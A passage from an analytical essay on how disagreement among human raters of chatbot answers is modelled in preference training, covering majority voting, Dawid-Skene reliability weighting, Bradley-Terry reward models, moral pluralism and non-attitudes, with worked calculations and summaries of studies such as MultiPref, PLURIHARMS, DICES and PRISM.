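0.755³ + 3 × 0.755² × 0.245 = 0.85

With five raters, the majority is correct if five, four or three of them are right, which has a probability of 0.245 + 0.398 + 0.258 = 0.90. With eleven raters, the probability rises to 97%. A developer who collects five labels for each pair would cut the error rate from about one in four to one in ten.

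The result depends on raters making independent errors. Suppose instead that they all tend to prefer confident-sounding answers, and that the worse answer sounds more confident in a fifth of the pairs. If they are right on 17.5% of those pairs and 90% of the rest, their average accuracy is again 75.5%.

| Number of raters | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
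| 1 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 85% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 11 | 97% | 80% |

Adding raters can't raise the last column above about 80%, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on the misleading pairs. The bias also makes the raters look more accurate than they are. Any two of them agree on 80% of pairs, from which someone who assumed independent errors would infer an accuracy of 89%.

When a moral split is real, the same arithmetic gives only the chance that a panel sides with the larger camp. If 75.5% of people firmly favour answer A, a random panel of five picks A 90% of the time.

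A panel can also easily side with the smaller camp when the camps are close in size. In the kidney example from Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9% of responses favoured patient A. If that split reflected firm views, a panel of five would choose A only about 55% of the time, and two such panels would disagree almost half the time.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Majority voting gives every rater the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to learn how reliable each rater is without any answer key. Its central device is the confusion matrix, a table for each rater that records how often he or she gives each label when the true label is A, and how often when it is B. The method runs as follows:

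1. Make a first estimate of the true label for every item, usually from the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these estimates and fill in that rater's confusion matrix. Also record how common each true label is.
3. Estimate the true labels again, this time using the matrices. For each possible true label, multiply how common it is by the probability that each rater would have given the label he or she gave. Rescale the products so that they add up to 1.
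4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, one good rater can outweigh two poor ones. Suppose both labels are equally common, two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. The product for A is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018, and the product for B is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072. The method therefore puts the probability of B at 80%, even though most raters chose A.

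Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable as before under the estimated matrices. The process can still settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting estimate.

### Reliability weighting in preference training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid-Skene method to pairs of chatbot answers. They assume each pair has a hidden true preference, which can be A, B or a tie. They describe this preference as a statistical summary of conflicting labels and say they do not mean to force one objectively correct answer. A rater's reliability score is the share of labels they get right, averaged across the three possible true preferences, so someone who labelled at random would score about 0.33. The researchers drop pairs whose estimated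 preference is a tie, and in training they give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree more strongly.

The researchers used 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, labelled by 227 people, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. Average reliability was 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first label on every pair as coming from one person, the second from another, and so on, up to six. Each of these assumed raters may combine the labels of many people. Both sets of labels concerned helpfulness, so the method's effect on moral labels remains untested.

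The researchers trained language models on the resulting pairs, mostly with variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. They measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of GPT-4 on two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Across two language models, three training methods and both datasets, 32 of 36 win rates rose and 15 of the rises were statistically significant. For the Llama 3 model trained on MultiPref with DPO, the separate parts of the method had these effects:

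| Labels used for training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Adjusted for answer length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted combination of labels | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Without labels that raters marked as unsure | 38.67% | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| Extra weight for agreement only | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Dawid-Skene labels and extra weight | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |

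Most of the gain came from the Dawid-Skene labels, but some of it may come from leaving out contested pairs rather than from more correct labels. The method raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%. Since the researchers dropped ties in every condition, the Dawid-Skene training set kept about 7,400 pairs, compared with about 9,200 in the unweighted set. Removing the unsure labels is a weak test of this explanation because it took out only 4% of individual labels. A better test would drop as many pairs as the Dawid-Skene condition did, starting with those on which raters were most divided.

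Cao and colleagues estimate reliability during training instead of beforehand. Their method gives each rater one number, the probability that his or her label is correct, and combines it with the language model's current view of the pair. Take a rater with a reliability of 0.9 who chooses answer A when the model gives A only a 5% chance of being better. The probability that the label is correct is then:

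(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

Training on this pair would push the model mainly towards answer B. The model's own preference therefore helps determine whether a person's label is treated as a mistake. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could lead the method to rely on wrong labels, but they saw no such failure with the models they used. On MultiPref, their method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model.

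Simpler methods allow for a fixed amount of error. Label smoothing, for instance, trains a model to give every label a probability slightly below 1. In a comparison on a different dataset, again scored by length-adjusted win rate, it beat the method of Cao and colleagues in two of eight combinations of model and training method.

### How the method scores a consistent moral minority

Suppose five people label ten pairs of answers about training pets. In every pair, answer A rejects physical discipline and answer B explains a mild form of it. On four pairs, answer A also contains a serious factual mistake, so everyone who pays attention chooses B. On the other six, raters 1, 2 and 3 choose A because they think hitting an animal is wrong, while rater 4 considers mild discipline acceptable and chooses B. Rater 5 tosses a coin for every pair and matches the majority on half the pairs in each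 group.

The majority vote gives a first estimate of A on six pairs and B on four. The confusion matrices then contain these figures:

| Rater | Chooses A when the estimate is A | Chooses B when the estimate is B | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, firm minority view | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 5, coin tosser | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

Repeating the steps changes nothing, because raters 1 to 3 already match every estimate. Rater 4 would give the same ten labels next month, yet gets the same reliability score as someone who never read the answers. If two of the first three raters were replaced by people who share rater 4's opinion, the estimate on the six disputed pairs would switch to B, and the remaining opponent of physical discipline would be scored as unreliable.

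The scores also make the disagreement look smaller. When the coin lands on A, four of the five raters (80%) choose A. Weighting the votes by reliability gives A 3.5 of 4 votes (87.5%), so the pair would count for more in training under Huang and colleagues' scheme.

Some methods go further and reverse a dissenter's labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α to the Bradley-Terry formula for each rater:

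P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(A) − r(B))))

A positive α means the rater tends to agree with the learned scores, a value near zero means the labels are uninformative, and a negative value means each label counts as evidence for the opposite answer. In simulations where the correct scores were known and most raters were reliable, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. But if every score and every α changes sign, the formula predicts exactly the same labels, so the labels alone can't show which side is right. Training follows the side with more raters, so in a moral dispute the method could count a minority's labels as support for the position the minority rejects.

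Reliability methods can also help find such a minority. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights raters by how their labels vary together across items. In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, this generally beat majority voting when some raters made far more errors than others. The weights can also reveal a group that consistently differs from the majority, and the researchers suggest that a developer could then learn that group's preferences separately. Their evidence comes from simulated raters judging robot movements, so real moral minorities may be harder to detect.

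### When disagreement should be reduced

Kraus and Kroll define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and they argue that only some tasks have a true label to hide. They sort tasks into three types:

| Type of task | Example | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest content: anyone can observe the answer | Counting how often a name occurs in a document | Reduce it |
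| Latent pattern: guidelines can define the categories, but some items are ambiguous | Classifying images | Remove mistakes, keep reasonable differences |
| Latent projective: raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience | Identifying sexist or political language | Remove mistakes, keep the rest as information |

Many moral preference labels belong to the third type. Labels assigned from a written list of harms, as in BeaverTails, are closer to the second type.

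Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot study for doubtful cases. The researcher checks whether each disagreement came from a mistake, a flaw in the task or an ambiguous category, and whether clearer wording could settle it. If raters still have to rely on personal judgment, the disagreement should stay in the data. Practice rounds and short sessions reduce errors in all three types of task.

Higher agreement after such changes doesn't prove that the labels have improved. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their raters agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. A developer could likewise write rules that make harm labels consistent but no longer match what people mean by harm.

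Developers who keep disagreement in their data may still have to act on one answer. In a case study, Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people whether questions put to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based response. Each person judged ten of 50 questions, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21. They averaged the responses to each question, found that most averages leaned towards "yes", and chose the stricter of two filters for a company's chatbot. Using one filter for all users leaves little alternative, but those who answered "no" had no more effect on the outcome than they would have had under majority voting.

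### The Bradley-Terry reply

Defenders of standard training can answer that it already allows for uncertainty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater whose scores for two answers differ by 0.2 picks the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. Labels on close calls should therefore vary, and the model learns from that variation how close the call was. Experiments with repeated choices do find that people change their minds more often on close calls. This is a good reply as long as the developer trains on all the labels rather than only the majority's choice.

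The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters share the same scores. Suppose 70% of raters score answer A 3 points above answer B, and the other 30% score it 3 points below. Each rater has a strong preference and follows it 95% of the time, but the pooled labels favour A by only 68% to 32%. The model fits this with a score difference of 0.76, a mild preference for A that no rater holds. Zhang and colleagues found experimentally that standard reward models of this kind do not account for such divergence between raters.

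A developer with many labels per pair could detect the problem by adding a third answer, C. If the larger group places C another 3 points below B and the smaller group places it 3 points above B, 68% of the pooled labels will also favour B over C. Score differences add up in a Bradley-Terry model, so it should predict that A beats C 82% of the time. A would actually win 70% of the time, because nearly everyone in the larger group chooses A and nearly everyone in the smaller group chooses C.

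The trust values of Hosseini and colleagues would fit this example, because the smaller group ranks the answers in exactly the reverse order. But a single trust value would misrepresent a rater who shares the majority's views on honesty and rejects its views on animals. That rater would look moderately unreliable on both subjects, when describing their labels accurately requires a separate set of scores.

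## The view that disagreement reports different moral outlooks

The main alternative to the error view is that some raters disagree because they weigh moral considerations differently. On the prompt about physically disciplining a pet, for example, one rater may give most weight to the animal's suffering and another to the owner's freedom to decide. The two would still disagree if asked again, and a majority label leaves out their disagreement.

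*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) puts the idea into a statistical model. The label a rater gives on a particular occasion depends on what that rater believes the label should be, plus noise from the labelling process. Under the error view, all raters share one underlying truth for each item. Under the rival view, beliefs can differ between raters, and people also misclick and lose concentration. But raters can hold different beliefs about a label for non-moral reasons, such as a taste for short answers. Supporting the rival view therefore requires evidence that the differences are stable and that they come from moral values.

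### From "crowd truth" to human label variation

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave an early version of this view in computer science. They studied how people interpret sentences and argued that many people's labels for the same sentence show the range of reasonable interpretations. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which develops the same approach, explains that most datasets hide this range because researchers either hire too few people to label each item or merge the labels by majority vote.

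Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, brought several lines of this research together under her term "human label variation", which covers disagreement, subjectivity and items with more than one plausible answer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) says that most of the literature since then treats such variation as either signal or noise, and does not itself assume in advance that it is one or the other. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, criticize developers for treating human disagreement as technical noise, which they call a "consensus trap". This criticism is too broad, because some disagreement is technical noise.

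Much of this research also concerns language more than ethics. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) lists several sources of variation, including unclear pronouns, sarcasm, and phrases that some groups accept and others find offensive. Two people who read a pronoun differently may have identical moral views. We therefore can't conclude much about moral labels from general evidence of label variation without checking what the raters disagreed about.

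### Why raters preferred different chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They drew up a list of causes from 100 random diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 more diverging pairs from each dataset by cause and agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

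| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
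| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only three of the ten causes of disagreement look moral: safety, complying versus refusing, and different ways of refusing. In one example, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one answer complies while the other refuses. Together, the three causes account for 25% to 41% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, or 10% to 16% of all its pairs. These are ranges because a pair can't belong to both refusal categories but can belong to one of them and to safety. Even these figures may overstate moral disagreement, since a rater comparing two refusals may be judging only their tone. In HelpSteer2, the same causes account for 4% of diverging pairs and about 1% of all pairs. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the gap, because MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

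Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than errors. They inferred this from the text of the pairs, without asking the raters to explain their choices or judge the pairs again. A reader can see that one answer is much longer than the other, but not whether the rater who chose the longer one has a lasting preference for long answers.

Their tests of reward models bear on the Bradley-Terry reply that a model trained on all the labels can learn how contested a pair is. They used the gap between a model's two scores to pick out pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite answers. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that this method ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model had an AUROC of 0.458 when trained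 on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every rater's label, so keeping all the labels did not help.

A different kind of reward model gives each answer a mean score and a variance, and treats a pair as divisive when the means are close relative to the spread. This raised the AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with almost no change in how accurately the model predicted individual choices. The model is still a weak detector of disagreement, but the improvement shows that the labels contain information about disagreement that a single score per answer loses.

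Language models that grade other models' answers also tend to pick a winner where people are split. On MultiPref, the automated judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where raters diverged and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. When raters disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, it favoured the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A developer who relied on such a judge would reward one side of a moral dispute, possibly without knowing it.

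### What raters' traits predict

If raters disagreed only because of random slips, knowing who they were would not help to predict their labels. Li and colleagues built PLURIHARMS partly to test this. They had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from benign to clearly harmful, and selected 150 of the results, favoring borderline cases. Raters should therefore disagree more on these prompts than on ordinary chatbot traffic.

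The 100 raters, all in the United States, also answered questions about their background, moral values, empathy and experience of online toxicity. Li and colleagues excluded eight other people who had failed attention checks. The remaining raters gave three plainly harmful prompts an average of 92 out of 100 and three plainly benign ones an average of 7, so they were not simply guessing. Regression models then explained these shares of the variance in the harm scores:

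| Information given to the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Traits, prompt features, and combinations of the two | 30.0% |

Raters with more experience of online toxicity and heavier social media use gave higher scores. More educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. These are differences in overall severity, but the view that raters weigh values differently predicts, more specifically, that certain people react more strongly to certain kinds of harm.

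Li and colleagues found such combinations, but they were small. The largest, with a standardized coefficient of 0.036, linked sexual content with a factor that contrasts authority and power with universalism and benevolence. If harm scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, a rater one standard deviation further towards authority adds about one extra point for each standard deviation of sexual content. The researchers selected these combinations from hundreds of possible ones, so some of the weaker ones may be due to chance.

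Li and colleagues reply that traits could never have explained much, because most variation lies between prompts. This is only partly convincing, because the prompt features left about 73% of the variance unexplained, and the 6.9% that traits explained is less than a tenth of that. Some of the remainder surely reflects differences between prompts that the listed features missed. The rest could be moral outlooks that the questionnaires failed to capture, different ways of using the scale, or noise.

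A second experiment suggests that part of the disagreement comes from consistent differences between raters. GPT-4.1 received one person's scores for 100 prompts and predicted that person's scores for the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it received the group's average scores instead. Raters therefore had habits that carried over from one set of prompts to another. But a habit of scoring everything 20 points higher than others would carry over too, even if the person ranked harms the same way they did. When GPT-4.1 received only a written summary of the person's values, which it had inferred from the same scores, the error was 23.3 points. The summary produced less than half of the improvement that the scores did, either because it described the values badly or because much of the pattern had little to do with values.

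DICES, a collection of safety ratings from a demographically diverse pool of raters, is far larger. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the raters considered harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy.

Analysts can miss demographic effects in ratings of this kind if they test each trait alone. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), race or ethnicity had no effect on its own but strong effects in combination with gender or the severity of the harm. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. However, models with these combinations predicted the ratings about as well as models without them, so the combinations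 probably account for little of the total disagreement.

The DICES researchers say more work is needed to separate sincerely held beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not separate them.

### Three psychiatrists and their clinical outlooks

Demographic traits are only a rough indicator of moral outlook. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) instead asked raters to explain their standards. Three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They first discussed practice items in a 90-minute session, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on the eight criteria of a written rubric.

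The psychiatrists agreed poorly, with single-rater ICCs between 0.087 and 0.295. In interviews afterwards, each described a different clinical outlook. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Expert C stressed cultural context and wanted the chatbot to be explicit about its limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different principles, and that an average of their scores does not represent the clinical judgment of any of them.

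The experts disagreed most on how well a response communicated the chatbot's boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Random errors could not produce this pattern. Expert C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

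This apparent dispute about how chatbots should behave may instead be a difference in how the experts read the rubric. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A score of 2 describes a response that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A response that refers the user to a doctor without saying that it comes from an AI fits neither description well. Expert C may have applied the requirement for a role statement literally, while Expert A may have counted the referral as enough.

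The harm scores also fit the proposed outlooks less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. Expert C gave the highest average scores for the severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78. In the study's rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Expert C considered the responses safer than the other two psychiatrists did, and was strict mainly about boundaries and empathy. The researchers instead take high scores to mean more harm, and describe Expert C as seeing the responses as both more dangerous and less helpful. Scores this close to the top of the scale also vary little between responses, which lowers an ICC even when raters largely agree that the responses are safe.

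The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so it can't show whether other clinicians who share Expert C's concern for culture would score the same way. The interviews came after the scoring, so the experts may partly have been finding reasons for scores they had already given. Jafari and colleagues present the work as an existence proof that needs replication, and they note that each expert scored each response only once. Their study is good evidence that careful, trained people can apply consistently different standards, but weaker evidence that those standards come from different values.

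### Preferring one answer while accepting both

Even a real difference in preference may not be a moral conflict, because a rater who has to choose between two answers may find both acceptable. For example, two raters might compare answers to the question of when Malaysia became independent. One might prefer 1957, when Malaya became independent, and the other 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Each could accept the other's answer, but their forced choices would be recorded as a disagreement.

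Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, therefore let raters accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. On these prompts, a developer who kept only the most accepted answer would have discarded another that also had majority support. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations.

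The 79% is less telling than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the chance of a given answer winning at least two of three votes would be:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.72

By the same calculation, about 80% of prompts would then have two or three such answers. General leniency alone would therefore produce the observed figure, without any special agreement about particular answers. A stricter test gives a similar result. All three participants accepted two or more of the same answers on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% if they had accepted answers at random. With 107 prompts, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

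Individual participants did often accept more than one answer, in 225 of 321 cases, though the instructions may have encouraged this by telling them that there was no single correct answer. Chua and colleagues did not ask which acceptable answer each participant liked best, so they could not count how often people with different favourites accept each other's. But their results make it risky to read a forced choice as a rejection of the other answer. A 60% to 40% split on a pair of answers could come from two groups that each reject the other's choice, or from people who would all accept either answer.

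### What a stable split would prove

If some raters call a prompt harmful every time they see it and others never do, they may still be answering different questions. For example, one PLURIHARMS prompt asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. One rater may score how bad the worst outcome would be, and another how likely it is. Each rater could repeat their own score exactly, even if both agree about the severity, the likelihood and the ethics. Researchers need separate tests of how raters interpret the criterion to distinguish this from moral disagreement.

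Raters might also disagree about facts. A rater who thinks the answer would give a vulnerable person new ideas has reason to score the prompt higher than one who thinks such a person already has those ideas. Correlations between scores and raters' traits do not rule this out. In PLURIHARMS, experience of online toxicity was one of the strongest predictors of high scores. That experience could change people's values, but it could equally change what they expect to happen when someone posts or reads toxic material.

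If the split does come from values, moral philosophy offers two ways to interpret it. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. They can accept that people disagree firmly and permanently, and still hold that one side is wrong. For example, many people once consistently defended slavery, but it was still wrong. On this view, a stable minority label may be mistaken, but the majority label may just as well be, so a realist has no general reason to trust a majority vote.

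A pluralist believes that several answers can be valid, because reasonable people may rank values such as loyalty and fairness differently. Chua and colleagues take this position when they define the valid answers to a prompt as all those acceptable under a legitimate cultural, historical or moral perspective, however few people choose them. Someone still has to decide which perspectives are legitimate, and they can't do that by counting labels. Few pluralists would accept every view that a rater holds consistently.

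Aroyo and Welty go beyond pluralism when they claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and most closely related to agreement and consensus. A realist would reject this claim. It also makes minority labels harder to defend, since a label with 80% support would seem closer to the truth than one with 20%. The case for recording disagreement doesn't depend on the claim, because a realist can want to keep dissenting labels in case the dissenters are right, and a pluralist can want to keep them because the dissenters' position may be reasonable.

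### Keeping the split in the data

Developers can preserve disagreement in two main forms, which *Rethinking Ground Truth* calls soft labels and disaggregated labels. A soft label gives the share of raters who chose each label, such as 70% harmful and 30% harmless. Only disaggregated labels, which keep each rater's answer, show whether the same people are in the minority on prompt after prompt.

Either form requires several raters per item. When the budget is limited, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* recommends that each rater judge fewer items so that more raters can judge each one. This gives a better estimate of how raters split on an item but less information about each rater. The personalised predictions in PLURIHARMS relied on 100 scores from each person, which few commercial labelling projects would pay for.

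Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their outlook before they start, so that developers can publish separate scores for each outlook. They would also treat expert disagreement on a topic as a warning that calls for more cautious behaviour or human review. Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, so that a model does not lose points for taking a defensible side.

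The obvious objection is that a chatbot must still choose a response when raters disagree. If a user asks how to discipline a pet physically, it has to either fulfil the request or refuse, even if 70% of raters oppose answering. Refusing whenever any group of raters objects would let the strictest group decide. Adapting to each user's values would give instructions to the people most willing to hit their pets, and the answer affects the pet too. Presenting several views works for a question about whether physical discipline is acceptable, but not for a request for instructions.

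The same problem arises with mental health chatbots. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones may leave users confused about what the chatbot is. The developer of a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose outlook suits that service, but the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

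Defenders of disaggregated labels can reply that a majority vote makes the same choice but hides it. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice for this reason. This is a good reason to keep the labels and show decision-makers who disagrees. Decision-makers would still have to decide how much weight a minority should get, and whether a view held by 30% of raters should have any influence over what the other 70% see.

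A published split can also differ from the actual division of opinion. Suppose that 100 raters split 70 to 30 on whether a prompt is harmful, but 40 of them had no opinion and answered at random. About 20 of those 40 would fall on each side, leaving 50 raters who thought the prompt harmful and 10 who thought it harmless. Among raters with an opinion, the split is 83% to 17%, so a soft label of 70% would make the minority look almost twice as large as it is.

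## The view that many labels report no settled preference

The third view is that many raters have no settled preference to report, whereas the first two assume that raters have preferences and report them well or badly in their labels.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions correlated only weakly from one survey to the next. On several issues, many people seemed to answer almost at random. Converse concluded that they had no attitude to report, and researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to RLHF and list later findings. People give non-attitudes to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant, and the spread of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know". Non-attitudes don't predict people's behavior and are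 inconsistent with their answers to related questions. Even well-informed people give them on questions they have never considered.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering instead of retrieving one from memory. They use whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, so a change in the question can change the answer. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

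A constructed preference still contains some information. Suppose a rater choosing between a blunt answer and a gentle one thinks of honesty 75% of the time, and so picks the blunt answer, and thinks of kindness the other 25%, and picks the gentle one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. A rater with a non-attitude might choose each answer half the time, which leaves nothing to learn. A retest would barely distinguish the two raters, because the first would repeat an earlier choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) and the second 50% of the time.

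### Moral preference reversals

In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) found that some moral judgments depend on whether people judge acts separately or together. Their six studies had 719 participants in total. In one scenario, someone directly kills one person to save many others, and in the other, someone indirectly causes one person's death and saves only a few. People rated the direct killing as morally worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect one as worse when they judged the two together. This reversal occurred even when the same people did both tasks.

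A plausible explanation is that the number of lives saved is hard to evaluate on its own. A reader who sees only one act can tell at once that the killing is direct, but has nothing to compare "many" with. Seeing both acts makes the difference in lives saved obvious.

Landy and colleagues found two more reversals with a matching task, in which participants typically adjust one option until both seem equally good. More people treated the direct killing as the better act when matching than when choosing between the acts or rating them. The researchers conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment.

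Developers collect preference data in both formats. MultiPref's raters compared two answers directly, while researchers derived HelpSteer2's preferences from separate scores for each answer. On a moral question, the same raters could favour opposite answers in the two formats and still repeat their judgments perfectly within each one. High test-retest reliability in one format therefore does not prove that a preference is settled.

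### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort the responses in preference data into four types:

| Type | What the rater does | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Leave the label out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
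| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task, misuses the scale or doesn't pay attention | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude, though perhaps one that is still forming | Train on the label and preserve differences between raters |

The last column gives Ghafouri and colleagues' main argument for separating the types. A standard noise model treats every inconsistent label as random error. A developer who knew the type could drop a label from someone with no opinion, but reword a question if a stray phrase had determined the answer. The type is hard to determine because a dataset records scores, not what raters were thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues infer it from the content of each item and the pattern of scores.

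### Repeated answers in PRISM

One of their two datasets contains real repeats. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn.

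Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-duplicate items that one participant had scored more than once. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. These 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers classified them as follows:

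| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Request for a piece of work | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All 44 pairs | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

In the most striking case, a participant wrote "Hello", the model offered to help, and the participant gave the same reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call the second case a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

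The 57% applies only to the 44 pairs that the researchers selected because the scores were far apart. The 25 non-attitudes among them make up 3.7% of the 683 pairs, and even that isn't a rate for labels in general, since many of the 683 pairs were not exact repeats.

The value-laden row matters most for moral labels, but it has only four pairs, and none of them is a non-attitude. The classification also depends on an assumption about what people can care about. The researchers looked for content on which they couldn't imagine a plausible preference, so greetings and thanks became non-attitudes almost by definition. They acknowledge that the sorting involved interpretation, but count the strong link between content and type as evidence for their scheme.

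Some of the 44 pairs may come from a single turn rather than from repeats over time. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two answers from the same model together, and these can be identical. One participant gave 100 and 50 to the same reply about "useful tips on better investing your money". Such a specific reply is more likely to have appeared twice in one turn than in two conversations. A participant who sees identical answers side by side may assume the task is to rank them. Side-by-side display can't fully explain the "Hello" case, because three scores for one model's reply require at least two turns.

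### A mean that does not fit

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that scores in the PRISM pairs differed by 23.7 points on average. This is hard to reconcile with only 20% of pairs differing by 15 points or more. Even if every other pair differed by 14 points, the inconsistent 20% would have to differ by about 63 points on average:

(23.7 − 0.80 × 14) / 0.20 = 62.5

The exact repeats among them differed by only 35.

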